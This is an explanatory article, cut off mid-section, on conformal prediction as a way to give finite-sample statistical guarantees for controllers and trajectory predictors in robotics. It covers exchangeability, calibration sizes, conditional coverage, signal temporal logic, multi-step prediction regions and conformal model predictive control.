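# Conformal prediction in formal verification and control since 2023

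## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and what must be assumed?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses the past errors of any predictive model to set a limit on its next error. The user measures the model's errors on cases that were not used to train it, and takes one of the larger errors as the limit. The error on a new case then stays within the limit with a probability that the user chose in advance, often 95 per cent. This holds whatever the size of the sample and the accuracy of the model, though a less accurate model gets a wider limit. The main condition is that the new case comes from the same source as the old ones; the exact requirement, called exchangeability, is defined below. Since about 2022, researchers in control engineering and formal verification have used the method to put probabilities on the behaviour of robots, vehicles and other machines with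 learned components.

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to do so. Verifying a controller means showing that the machine it controls meets a stated requirement, for instance that a car never comes within a metre of a cyclist. In the strict sense, verification means proving that the requirement holds for all possible behaviours, across every starting position, disturbance and sensor reading within the stated limits.

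Proofs of this kind are very hard to obtain when the control loop contains a neural network. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao et al., 2024) explains why. Checking what a network can output over a range of inputs is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the network's size. Complete algorithms, which approve a network exactly when it meets the requirement, can therefore take too long on large networks. Faster algorithms use an over-approximation, a set that contains all true outputs and some impossible ones, so they never approve a faulty network but fail to approve many sound ones.

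Cameras and pedestrians add a different difficulty, because a proof over all inputs needs a description of all inputs. Nobody has a formula for the set of images a camera could capture on a street, or an equation of motion for a person crossing the road. In the survey's model of a robot among people, the engineer knows the robot's dynamics, but the people move according to an unknown probability distribution that the engineer can only sample.

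In the statistical alternative, the engineer shows that an input drawn at random from some distribution leads to acceptable behaviour with probability at least 1 − δ, rather than showing that all admissible inputs do. The engineer chooses δ, the failure probability, to be small. The claim therefore depends on the distribution. Sometimes the distribution comes with the problem, as when the inputs are recordings of real traffic. Sometimes the engineer chooses it, for example by sampling starting positions uniformly from a box. In that case "95 per cent" means 95 per cent of the box, regardless of how often the machine will start in the rest of it. Lindemann and colleagues advise their readers to check which case applies.

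### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction has several variants, and the one on which the survey relies throughout is split conformal prediction. It takes four steps.

1. Divide the available data into a training set and a calibration set of K cases. Fit the model on the training set alone.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a prediction or a run turned out, with larger values meaning worse. The plainest choice is the size of the prediction error. Compute the score for each of the K calibration cases.
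3. Choose δ, sort the K scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. Call this score C.
4. For a new case, form the prediction region: the set of all outcomes whose score would not exceed C. If the score is the distance between the predicted and the actual position of a pedestrian, the region is a disc of radius C around the prediction.

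With K = 100 and δ = 0.05, p is ⌈101 × 0.95⌉ = 96, so the radius is the 96th smallest of the 100 errors. Using the 96th error instead of the 95th makes the guarantee exact for a finite sample, as the proof below shows.

The choice of score largely determines whether the result is useful, though it does not affect whether the guarantee holds. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook on the statistics of the method, call it the most important decision in applying the method. Using the plain prediction error as the score gives regions of the same width everywhere, which are wider than necessary where the model is accurate. Dividing the error by an estimate of the outcome's noise at each input, fitted on the training data, gives regions that are wider for harder cases and narrower for easier ones.

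Conformal prediction is much older than its use in control. In *Learning by Transduction* (1998), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik sought a confidence measure for each prediction of a support-vector machine, a classifier that bases its decision on a small number of critical training examples. Their method added the new example to the data under each possible label in turn, refitted the classifier each time and counted the critical examples. The validity of the confidence measure rested on an argument about permuting the data. On handwritten postal digits, with 800 training examples and 100 test examples, the method made five mistakes in telling a 2 from a 7, while the ordinary support-vector machine made one. The three then turned to attaching their confidence measure to the ordinary machine's predictions. Refitting the model for every candidate label takes a lot of computation. The split version,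 which Angelopoulos and colleagues trace to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and others, avoids this refitting. Control engineers began using conformal prediction around 2022 and 2023. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists among earlier work *Safe planning in dynamic environments using conformal prediction* and *Multi-agent reachability calibration with conformal prediction*, the latter from the 2023 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control.

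### Exchangeability and the rank argument

The guarantee depends on one property of the scores, exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so that every ordering of the same values is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, although they are dependent because each draw changes what remains. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a small example that fits neither case: two binary quantities that take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the two quantities leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but knowing one changes the probabilities for the other.

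This proof of the guarantee assumes that the K calibration scores and the new case's score, R₀, are exchangeable and that no two of them are equal. Every ordering of the K+1 scores is then equally likely, so when they are sorted by size, R₀ has probability 1/(K+1) of being in any given position.

C is the p-th smallest calibration score. If R₀ ≤ C, at most p − 1 calibration scores lie below R₀, so R₀ is among the p smallest of all K + 1 scores. If R₀ > C, at least p calibration scores lie below it, so it is not. The probability that R₀ ≤ C is therefore p/(K+1). Since p is (K+1)(1−δ) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − δ. Rounding up adds less than one to p, so the probability also stays below 1 − δ + 1/(K+1), and C is never very conservative. Ties between scores can push the probability above the upper bound, but the lower bound still holds.

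The argument requires no assumptions about the model, the shape of the error distribution or the number of dimensions. It does require that the calibration cases and the new case be treated the same way. The training data therefore cannot also serve as calibration data, because a model usually does better on the examples it was fitted to, and their scores would be too small compared with the new case's score.

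In robotics, successive prediction errors within a single run tend to be similar, so the time steps of one drive are not exchangeable, though whole runs recorded independently usually are. Exchangeability can also fail when an engineer calibrates in a simulator and deploys on a street, or calibrates in summer and deploys in winter. A new controller may also provoke reactions from pedestrians that the old one did not. In each of these cases, the new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank among the calibration scores, so the rank argument does not apply. The available remedies require further assumptions, widen the prediction regions or weaken the guarantee.

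### How many runs are needed

The position p must not exceed K, because there are only K calibration scores to choose from. When p comes out as K + 1, the method can only return an infinite limit, which is valid and worthless. A finite limit thus requires ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉ ≤ K. As K is a whole number, the rounding makes no difference to the inequality, which becomes (K+1)(1−δ) ≤ K, and after rearranging

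K ≥ (1−δ)/δ.

For δ = 0.05, at least 0.95/0.05 = 19 runs are needed. With 19 runs, the limit is the score at position ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, which is the worst on record. With 18 runs, the position would be ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = 19, but there are only 18 scores.

A laboratory with one robot can collect nineteen runs in an afternoon, which partly explains the method's appeal. But the number of runs required grows quickly as the tolerated failure rate falls, to 99 for one failure in a hundred, 999 for one in a thousand, and 999,999 for one in a million. Safety claims for aircraft or large fleets of cars concern rates near one in a million. Conformal prediction on recorded runs is most practical for failure probabilities of a few per cent.

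### Whose 95 per cent?

The probability in the rank argument is over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. This probability, called marginal coverage, is how often the limit would hold if someone repeated the procedure many times, each time collecting a new calibration set, computing a new C and testing it on one new case.

An engineer who has collected calibration data once and is about to ship a robot, however, needs to know what share of future runs will stay below C, which is now a fixed number. This share is called the calibration-conditional coverage, and it depends on which runs were drawn for calibration. If the 19 calibration runs happened to be easy ones, C is too small, and it stays the same for all later runs.

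If the scores from the 19 runs are independent and share a continuous distribution, their percentiles in that distribution are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true coverage of C is the largest of these percentiles. It is below x only if all 19 percentiles are, which happens with probability x¹⁹. The true coverage is therefore below 0.95 with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38.

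Suppose a thousand laboratories each calibrate the same robot on their own 19 runs and announce a 95 per cent guarantee. That figure is exactly right on average across the laboratories. But about 380 of them have a limit whose true coverage is below 95 per cent, including about 135 below 90 per cent and about 14 below 80 per cent. No laboratory can tell from its own 19 scores which group it is in.

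The curve x¹⁹ is the cumulative distribution function of Beta(19, 1), one of a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. More generally, Lindemann and colleagues state that for independent scores with a continuous distribution, the calibration-conditional coverage follows a Beta(K + 1 − m, m) distribution, where m is (K+1)δ rounded down. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) credits the corresponding guarantee for split conformal prediction to a 2012 paper by Vovk. For δ = 0.05 and three calibration set sizes, the Beta distribution gives the following figures.

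| Calibration runs K | Score used as limit | Standard deviation of true coverage | Sets with true coverage below 95% | Sets with true coverage below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest | 4.8 points | 38% | 14% |
| 100 | 96th smallest | 2.1 points | 44% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 951st smallest | 0.7 points | 48% | fewer than one in a million |

More calibration data make any shortfall below 95 per cent coverage smaller, but not less likely. The probability of a shortfall rises towards one half, because the distribution of true coverage becomes nearly symmetric around its mean. With a thousand calibration runs, the true coverage is very probably between 93.5 and 96.5 per cent, and few engineers would worry about the difference. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines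 how often an engineer gets a bad calibration set.

The distinction matters most when one calibration serves many deployments. If a manufacturer computes C once and installs it in ten thousand delivery robots, all of them share the luck of that one draw, so it does not average out over the fleet. A buyer then needs a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the calibration set, the true coverage is at least 1 − δ. The Beta law gives such guarantees directly. If C is again the largest score, its true coverage is below 95 per cent with probability 0.95 to the power K, which falls under 0.05 once K reaches 59. Fifty-nine runs therefore give 95 per cent confidence that C has at least 95 per cent coverage, whereas 19 suffice for 95 per cent coverage on average over calibration sets. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026)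 uses the inverse of the Beta distribution to choose calibration sizes in this way. Concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's give guarantees of the same form.

### Coverage in the situation at hand

A passenger may want an even stronger guarantee, one that holds for this intersection, in this light, with these people on the kerb. Neither marginal nor calibration-conditional coverage provides it, because both average over the inputs that the machine may meet. Suppose that 4 per cent of a robot's runs take place in fog, and that the limit holds in 99 per cent of clear runs but in none of the foggy ones. Overall coverage is then 0.96 × 0.99, or just over 95 per cent, which still satisfies a 95 per cent guarantee.

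If the engineer can name and record fog as a category, they can calibrate separately on foggy runs, provided there are at least 19 of them. The same works for any finite list of categories with enough data in each. It does not give a guarantee for each exact input when inputs vary continuously, as images and positions do. No calibration case will have exactly the same input as the new one, and nearby cases carry no information about it without some assumption that similar inputs lead to similar errors. Without it, the errors could be far larger at that one point, or in a neighbourhood too small for any sample to have hit. Lindemann and colleagues state that coverage conditional on the input is impossible to guarantee without further assumptions, such as a finite set of possible inputs. Choosing a different score does not remove this limit.

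Scores that adapt to the input, like the scaled error described earlier, often make coverage more even across situations, but how even it becomes has to be measured for each application. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) focuses on how to measure this evenness.

### Requirements over time

So far the score has been a prediction error. In verification one would rather score a whole run against a requirement, and for this the field has a standard language. Signal temporal logic, or STL, builds requirements from simple conditions on the state, such as "the distance to the obstacle is at least 1 metre", with the connectives "and", "or" and "not" and with operators that refer to time. The two most common are G, for "always", and F, for "eventually", each with a time interval attached. The requirement that a robot stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle during steps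 0 to 3, and come within 0.5 metres of its goal at some point in the same period, reads

φ = G[0,3] (d − 1 ≥ 0) ∧ F[0,3] (0.5 − g ≥ 0),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, g the distance to the goal, and ∧ means "and".

A run either meets φ or does not, and the robustness value measures how close it came to failing. Each simple condition has its own margin, here d − 1 and 0.5 − g. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the interval, since a single violation is enough to break it. "Eventually" takes the largest, since the condition only has to hold once. "And" takes the smaller value of its two parts, and "not" reverses the sign. The following example is a run of four steps, with distances in metres.

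| Step | d | g | d − 1 | 0.5 − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −3.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The "always" part has the value 0.4, from the close pass at step 1, and the "eventually" part has the value 0.2, from the arrival at step 3. The robustness value of the run is the smaller of the two, 0.2. It is positive, so the run meets the requirement, by 20 centimetres. If the robot had passed 0.9 metres from the obstacle, the "always" part and the robustness value would both have been −0.1. The robustness value needs some care when a requirement mixes units, because the minimum then compares a margin of 0.2 metres with a margin of 0.2 seconds, for example.

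The negative of a robustness value is a nonconformity score. Larger scores are worse, and a score above zero means the run violates the requirement. If the limit C is below zero, the engineer reports that the requirement holds. The probability that the engineer makes this report and the next run violates the requirement is at most δ.

The survey applies the principle to a single network before applying it to whole systems. In a simulated example, a network uses a robot's initial position, heading and speed to predict where the robot will be ten time steps later, and the prediction must fall inside a disc of radius 3. The score is the squared distance of the prediction from the centre of the disc, minus 9, so negative values lie inside. The target coverage was 95 per cent. Over 500 repetitions with fresh data, the observed coverage was 0.962, 0.964 and 0.960 for calibration sets of 100, 500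 and 1,000, and the average upper limit on the score was −0.51, −0.75 and −0.81. More calibration data therefore barely changed the coverage but moved the limit further into the safe range. The experiment included no competing method. The result also concerns only whether the network's predictions land in the disc, and a network can meet that requirement while mispredicting where in the disc the robot will be.

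### From a sensor error to a safe plan

Another example from the survey connects the statistics with control. A simulated robot moves in the plane and must visit two places whose exact locations it does not know. It must be within ε = 0.6 of the first at time 5, within 0.6 of the second at time 15, and within 0.2 of the known point (5, 5) at time 20. The first two visits must both succeed with probability at least 0.95, so δ is 0.05. The robot has one noisy sensor reading for each of the two places. The engineer does not know the noise distribution (in the simulation it is a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often than the bell curve does), but has K past cases with both the readings and the true locations recorded.

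The score for each past case is the larger of the two sensor errors. Split conformal prediction computes a limit C from the K scores, and with probability at least 0.95 both new readings lie within C of the truth. Because the score is the larger error, a single limit covers both sensors, and the 5 per cent failure probability does not have to be divided between them.

The planner then computes a sequence of control inputs under a constraint stricter than the original one. It cannot require that the robot come within 0.6 of the true location, which it does not know, so it requires that the robot come within 0.6 − C of the sensor reading. If p₅ is the robot's position at time 5, s₁ the reading and r₁ the true location, the triangle inequality gives

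‖p₅ − r₁‖ ≤ ‖p₅ − s₁‖ + ‖s₁ − r₁‖ ≤ (0.6 − C) + C = 0.6,

and the same holds for the second place at time 15. Were C equal to 0.1, for example, the robot would have to pass within 0.5 of each reading. A poor sensor makes C large and leaves the planner less room, and with C above 0.6 there would be no admissible plan at all. Statistical error has become a geometric margin, which an ordinary optimiser can handle without knowing anything about probability.

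Lindemann and colleagues checked the coverage of the sensor limit by repeating the procedure 500 times for each size of calibration set, with new calibration data and a new test case every time. They report 0.963 for K = 100, 0.947 for K = 500 and 0.957 for K = 1,000. There was no baseline and no hardware. With 500 repetitions, chance alone moves such a figure by about one percentage point in either direction, so all three are compatible with the target, and the 0.947 is no sign of a broken guarantee. (A count out of 500 can only produce multiples of 0.002, which these figures are not, so the tally behind them must have differed in some detail from the stated one.)

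Simulations can draw fresh calibration data for every test, but an experiment on a real robot usually has one calibration set and one batch of test runs. Its observed coverage therefore depends on the random draw of both. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the observed coverage follows an exact Beta-Binomial distribution. For 100 calibration runs and 500 test runs at a target of 95 per cent, the standard deviation is about 2.4 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 92 or 97 per cent in one such experiment is weak evidence for or against the guarantee.

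The plan should succeed somewhat more often than the sensor limit holds, because the triangle inequality covers the worst case, in which the sensor errs in exactly the direction that takes the robot away from its target, and most errors point elsewhere. The guarantee also depends on the noise being the same wherever the robot and the two places are, which is often not true of real sensors. A camera, for example, typically locates distant objects less accurately than near ones. A single C for all distances would then be larger than necessary for near objects and too small for distant ones, even if its average coverage remained at 95 per cent.

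## How can one guarantee cover a whole trajectory?

In the two-sensor example, one limit was enough because each case's score was the larger of its two errors. A network that predicts a pedestrian's path over the next 2.5 seconds, at eight positions per second, makes 20 predictions, each with its own error. For a robot to rely on these predictions to avoid the pedestrian throughout, all 20 regions must contain the pedestrian's true position. Calibrating each step separately at 95 per cent gives a much weaker guarantee for the whole path. If misses at different steps were independent, all 20 regions would be right in only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, of runs.

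### Whole runs as the unit of calibration

The 20 errors within one run are not exchangeable. They tend to grow with the distance into the future, so the largest is much more likely to occur at step 20 than at step 1.

Engineers instead record K separate runs and compare errors made the same number of steps ahead. The step-7 errors of K independent runs are exchangeable with the step-7 error of a new run, however strongly the steps within each run depend on one another. Each run therefore counts as only one calibration case, whatever its length. Cutting a long recording into 20 pieces does not produce 20 independent runs, since neighbouring pieces share the same person, place and weather. Lindemann and colleagues mention a method that calibrates on a single trajectory, but it assumes that the process settles into a stable distribution and that samples far apart in time are nearly independent.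 Adaptive conformal prediction, the subject of a later section, also updates its regions within one run, but it guarantees coverage only on average over the long run.

### Dividing the failure probability

The simplest way to cover all T steps is to run split conformal prediction once per step, with failure probability δ/T each time. The probability that at least one region fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, T × δ/T = δ (the union bound, or Boole's inequality). This holds however the steps depend on each other.

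This requires many more runs. Putting δ/T in place of δ in the earlier condition gives

K ≥ (1 − δ/T)/(δ/T) = T/δ − 1,

which for T = 20 and δ = 0.05 is 399 runs instead of 19. Even with 399 runs, the radius at each step is the worst error on record at that step.

The regions are also larger than necessary, by an amount that depends on how errors within a run are correlated. If the errors are independent, the union bound is nearly tight, because 20 regions at 99.75 per cent hold jointly with probability 0.9975²⁰, or 95.1 per cent. If a run that fails at one step fails at all of them, joint coverage is 99.75 per cent, well above the 95 per cent target. Forecasts of moving people are closer to this second case.

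### One score for the whole run

The alternative is to give each run a single number, its largest weighted error:

R = max(α₁R₁, α₂R₂, …, α_T R_T),

where R_t is the prediction error at step t and the α_t are positive weights, fixed before calibration. Independent runs have independent scores R, so ordinary split conformal prediction gives a limit C with R ≤ C with probability at least 1 − δ. A maximum is at most C exactly when every one of its terms is. The statement R ≤ C therefore means the same as

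R_t ≤ C/α_t for all t from 1 to T,

and the discs of radius C/α_t around the predictions all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof never adds up failure probabilities, so δ stays whole and 19 calibration runs again suffice for a finite limit.

Any positive weights give a valid guarantee, but poor ones give useless regions. If all weights equal 1, the last steps, where errors are largest, determine nearly every score. All discs then get the same radius, which may suit step 20 but is far too wide for step 1. Lindemann and colleagues correct this by using M additional runs and setting α_t to one divided by the largest error at step t among those runs. If the largest errors were 0.1 metres at step 1 and 1 metre at step 20, the weights are 10 and 1, and a calibrated C of 0.9 yields radii of 0.09 and 0.9 metres. The M runs may come from the predictor's training data but not from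 the calibration set, because if the weights were fitted to the calibration runs, the scores of those runs would no longer be representative of a new run's score.

### Optimising the weights

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, choose the weights by optimisation. They use one calibration set to look for the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimise the (1 − δ) quantile of R, and then compute C from a second set. Requiring the weights to sum to one prevents them from all being zero, and the paper proves that every weight is positive if all recorded errors are positive.

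The maximum inside R and the quantile outside it are both awkward for a solver. Encoding the maximum exactly requires a binary variable for every step of every run, to mark which error is the largest. The quantile is the solution of a small linear program, which Cleaveland and colleagues replace with its optimality conditions. Some of these conditions require the product of two non-negative variables to be zero, and such constraints give linear complementarity programming its name.

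The yes-or-no variables are unnecessary. Without them, the program requires only that R be at least as large as every weighted error, so R could exceed the true maximum. But raising a score never lowers a quantile, so the optimal value stays the same. In the pedestrian experiment below, dropping these variables cut the average solving time from 0.525 to 0.207 seconds, and the two optimal values differed by about two parts in a billion.

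The optimisation minimises the harmonic mean of the regions' radii, not their total area. The radius at step t is C/α_t and the weights sum to one, so the reciprocals of the radii sum to 1/C, and a smaller C means a smaller harmonic mean. Because small values count most in a harmonic mean, the method favours tight regions at the early steps. A designer who cares more about the later steps could use another objective on the first data set without affecting the guarantee.

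### What the experiments found

Lindemann and colleagues compared the three methods on pedestrians simulated with ORCA, a crowd simulator, using a recurrent neural network as the predictor. The target was 95 per cent coverage over T = 20 steps. They used 50 runs to set the weights, K = 596 runs for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

| Method | Average coverage of all 20 steps | Average time to compute weights | Region size |
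|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 0.994 | none needed | largest |
| Single score, simple normalisation | 0.946 | 0.00016 s | smaller |
| Single score, optimised weights | 0.946 | 0.083 s | smallest |

The sizes appear only in plots, so the table ranks them without giving numbers. With 596 runs, the union bound selects the largest calibration error at every step, because ⌈597 × 0.9975⌉ = 596. The single-score methods select the 568th smallest score. This difference matters most when a few runs have much larger errors than the rest. Optimising the weights takes little computing time at this scale, but Lindemann and colleagues warn that the time may rise steeply with more steps or runs.

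Both single-score averages are slightly below the target. If all 500 repetitions had used fresh data, chance would typically move such an average by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the repetitions probably shared data or the procedure differed in some detail from its description. The shortfall is small compared with the amount by which the union bound overshoots the target.

In their own version of this experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues drew 646 calibration runs from a pool of 1,291 and used 50 of them to optimise the weights. Over 100 random splits, average coverage was 0.956 with the optimised weights and 0.995 with the union bound. They also predicted the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet over 25 steps as it manoeuvred to avoid the ground, using 1,000 calibration runs. Average coverage was 0.953 with the optimised weights and 0.993 with the union bound. The regions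 shrank less for the jet than for the pedestrians, which Cleaveland and colleagues attribute to the rarity of very large altitude errors. Using 400 of the 1,000 jet runs for the weights gave slightly smaller regions than using 100, but coverage varied more from split to split because fewer runs remained for calibration.

### Modelling the dependence between steps

*Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) avoids the union bound by using a copula, a function that describes how several random quantities depend on one another, separately from how each is distributed. The method uses one calibration set to convert the error at each step into a percentile, which makes errors at early and late steps comparable. On a second set, it searches for the lowest percentile thresholds, one per step, that keep the required share of runs below all of them at once.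 It then converts the thresholds back into radii.

Sun and Yu compared this with the union bound at a target coverage of 90 per cent and averaged the results over three trials. The particle and drone data are simulated, with 2,250 calibration runs each. The Covid data had 100 series, and the Argoverse data are recordings of road traffic. Sizes are areas, or volumes for the drone, in the units of each data set.

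| Data | Steps | Union bound: coverage, size | Copula: coverage, size | Reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, low noise | 25 | 97.3%, 1.97 | 91.3%, 1.08 | 45% |
| Particles, high noise | 25 | 94.5%, 5.80 | 90.6%, 5.27 | 9% |
| Drone | 10 | 91.6%, 32.2 | 90.0%, 17.1 | 47% |
| Daily Covid cases, UK regions | 50 | 95.4%, 610 | 90.5%, 409 | 33% |
| Argoverse cars | 30 | 98.8%, 397 | 90.2%, 127 | 68% |

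For the cars, the text of the paper gives a reduction of 40 per cent, which does not match its figures. For the Covid data, a finite union bound over 50 steps at a target of 90 per cent requires 499 series, and there were only 100. The finite size in the table must therefore come from a version that omits the finite-sample correction and so has a weaker guarantee. The copula method's coverage also fell below 90 per cent in one of its three trials on these data, and Sun and Yu recommend the method only where calibration data are abundant.

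The proof of coverage also calls for caution, because it uses the second set of runs both to choose the thresholds and to certify them. With 25 or 50 thresholds to adjust, the search can overfit to that set, and a new run would then exceed some threshold more often than the runs in the set do. The problem shrinks as the set grows, and the averages in the table show no sign of it. Cleaveland and colleagues avoid it by choosing the weights and computing C on different runs.

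### Several agents at once

A robot in a crowd must predict the paths of several people. The union bound would divide δ among all combinations of person and step, so three pedestrians and 20 steps would require 60/0.05 − 1 = 1,199 calibration runs. Lindemann and colleagues extend the maximum to cover people as well as steps, with a separate weight for each combination. This still requires only 19 runs, and the weights allow wider discs for a person who is hard to predict without widening everyone else's.

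Each calibration case is now a complete scene. People who walk together react to one another, so three pedestrians in one recording do not count as three independent cases. The fixed list of weights also requires every scene to have the same number of agents, in corresponding roles.

### Regions that are not discs

A disc suits errors that are equally likely in all directions. But a pedestrian at a fork in a path goes left or right and almost never straight on. If a predictor outputs one average path, that path runs between the branches, and the disc around it must be wide enough to reach both. If the predictor can generate several possible futures, the score can be the distance from the true position to the nearest predicted one. The region is then a union of smaller discs, some around the left branch and some around the right.

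Another option is to estimate the probability density of the outcomes and keep every point where the density is high enough. Such regions can take almost any shape, which makes them hard to use in an optimiser. Tumu and colleagues propose a compromise in *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates* (2023). As *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) summarises it, the method uses a density estimate to group prediction errors from a first calibration set into clusters. It fits a simple convex shape (an ellipsoid, a box or a polytope) to each cluster. It then normalises the shapes' scores, so that clusters of different sizes are comparable, and combines them into one score. Split conformal prediction on a second calibration set determines how far to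 inflate or shrink the shapes, and the final region is their union. A planner can treat each convex piece as a separate obstacle.

### Regions that grow with the horizon

These methods make the regions less conservative, but they don't make the predictor more accurate. If the network is two metres off after several seconds, a valid region must be at least that wide. A controller that observes and replans at every step can partly avoid this problem by calibrating the largest one-step-ahead error in a run. The resulting regions stay small, and the guarantee still covers the whole run. The next section explains how a controller uses them.

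*eCP* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2026) reduces the prediction errors themselves by exploiting symmetry. Rotating a map by 90 degrees should rotate the predicted path by 90 degrees and change nothing else, but trained networks do this only approximately. Without retraining the network, the method rotates the observed path, runs the network, rotates the prediction back, and averages the results over several rotations. The averaged prediction is never farther from the truth than the separate predictions are on average, so when the data are statistically the same in all directions, the average error cannot rise. Coverage holds even if the data lack this symmetry, because the averaged network is still a fixed predictor and the rank argument applies to any fixed predictor.

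Bousias and colleagues tested the method on recorded pedestrian paths, with 12 predicted steps, a 95 per cent target and 15 random calibration splits. They reported a reduction in radius of about 28 per cent across all data sets and both predictors. That figure fits the results for SocialVAE, a network that generates several possible paths. Averaging over all rotations cut its radius by 25 to 28 per cent on every data set, which nearly halves the area. The figure is less representative of TUTR, a transformer, for which the reduction ranged from 4 to 46 per cent. With only eight rotations, TUTR's regions grew slightly on two data sets. The theory allows such growth because it bounds the average size of the errors in the tail, not the quantile that sets the radius. Average coverage stayed between 94.4 and 95.2 per cent with the averaged predictors. The experiments did not include a robot planning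 with the smaller regions.

Symmetry can also reduce the calibration data needed. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) considers networks that predict how a scene will evolve under a robot's actions and that respect a symmetry exactly. If the physical process has the same symmetry, rotating a run leaves its prediction errors unchanged, so a limit calibrated on one wedge of directions holds for all of them without a union bound. For a robot arm at a table, gravity and contact with the surface rule out most three-dimensional rotations, and the limit carries over only to those that leave the physics and the meaning of the robot's actions unchanged.

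## How does a controller use predicted regions to stay safe?

A controller that plans ahead can treat a prediction region as an obstacle. A robot that keeps its distance from the whole region also keeps its distance from any pedestrian inside it. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a control method with a proof, and several later planners extend it.

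The method is a form of model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, the controller computes the sequence of actions over a future horizon that minimises an objective, such as the distance travelled, subject to constraints. It applies the first action, observes the result and plans again.

The robot moves for T steps according to a known equation, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is its state and u its action. The engineer knows the pedestrians' behaviour only from recorded scenes. The robot is safe when c(x, y), a function of its state x and the pedestrians' positions y, is at least zero. It should stay safe for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

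The engineer first trains a trajectory predictor on part of the recordings. Lindemann and colleagues used a social LSTM, a recurrent neural network with one copy per pedestrian. The copies share information, so the forecast can reflect how people walk around one another. The network predicts one step at a time, and each prediction becomes the input for the next step.

The engineer uses the other recordings for calibration. For each prediction time t and each later time τ within the horizon, a scene's score is the largest prediction error among its pedestrians. Split conformal prediction turns these scores into a radius C(τ|t) that fails with probability at most δ/T. By the union bound, the probability that any of T such radii fails is at most δ. The engineer computes all the radii before the mission, so the robot only has to look them up.

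### Tightening the constraint

The planner does not know the true positions y, only the predictions ŷ. It therefore needs a condition on ŷ that implies c(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y in the region. Lindemann and colleagues assume that c is Lipschitz in y, which means that moving y by some distance changes c by at most L times that distance:

|c(x, y) − c(x, ŷ)| ≤ L ‖y − ŷ‖.

If the region holds, ‖y − ŷ‖ is at most C, so

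c(x, y) ≥ c(x, ŷ) − L ‖y − ŷ‖ ≥ c(x, ŷ) − L·C.

The right-hand side is at least zero whenever

c(x, ŷ) ≥ L·C,

and this is the constraint that the planner enforces.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian, so that c(x, y) = ‖x − y‖ − 0.5. When the pedestrian moves, the gap changes by at most the distance moved, so L = 1. With a calibrated error bound of 0.3 metres, the constraint becomes ‖x − ŷ‖ − 0.5 ≥ 0.3, so the robot must plan to stay at least 0.8 metres from the predicted position. If the pedestrian is 0.3 metres closer than predicted, at least 0.5 metres remain.

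The margin depends on how the engineer writes the requirement. The condition ‖x − y‖² − 0.25 ≥ 0 describes the same half-metre clearance, but the square changes faster at larger distances. In a workspace where distances reach 10 metres, the square's Lipschitz constant is 20. The tightened constraint is then ‖x − ŷ‖² ≥ 0.25 + 20 × 0.3 = 6.25, so the robot has to stay 2.5 metres from the prediction instead of 0.8.

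The method works with any predictor, including very simple ones. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) applies it to a robot that balances on a ball. Its simplest predictor fits straight-line motion at constant speed to the last few noisy observations of each obstacle. The planner represents obstacles as ellipses and enlarges each ellipse by the calibrated radius at every future step, leaving the rest of the controller unchanged.

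A smaller δ makes every radius larger, which makes the robot's path slower or longer. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents CP-SIPP, a path search algorithm that accounts for this trade-off. CP-SIPP extends a planner that looks for time intervals in which each location is free. It adds a discrete set of conformal confidence levels and searches for the fastest path that keeps the probabilistic guarantee.

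### Planning once or replanning

Under open-loop control, a robot plans once, at time 0, and follows the plan without using new observations. Its position at step 20 depends on a prediction made 20 steps earlier, so the proof requires the regions for all future steps, C(1|0) to C(T|0), to be correct. If they are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ, and the optimiser finds a plan, the robot meets the requirement throughout the mission with at least that probability. But the regions for late steps are large, and together they may block every path, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

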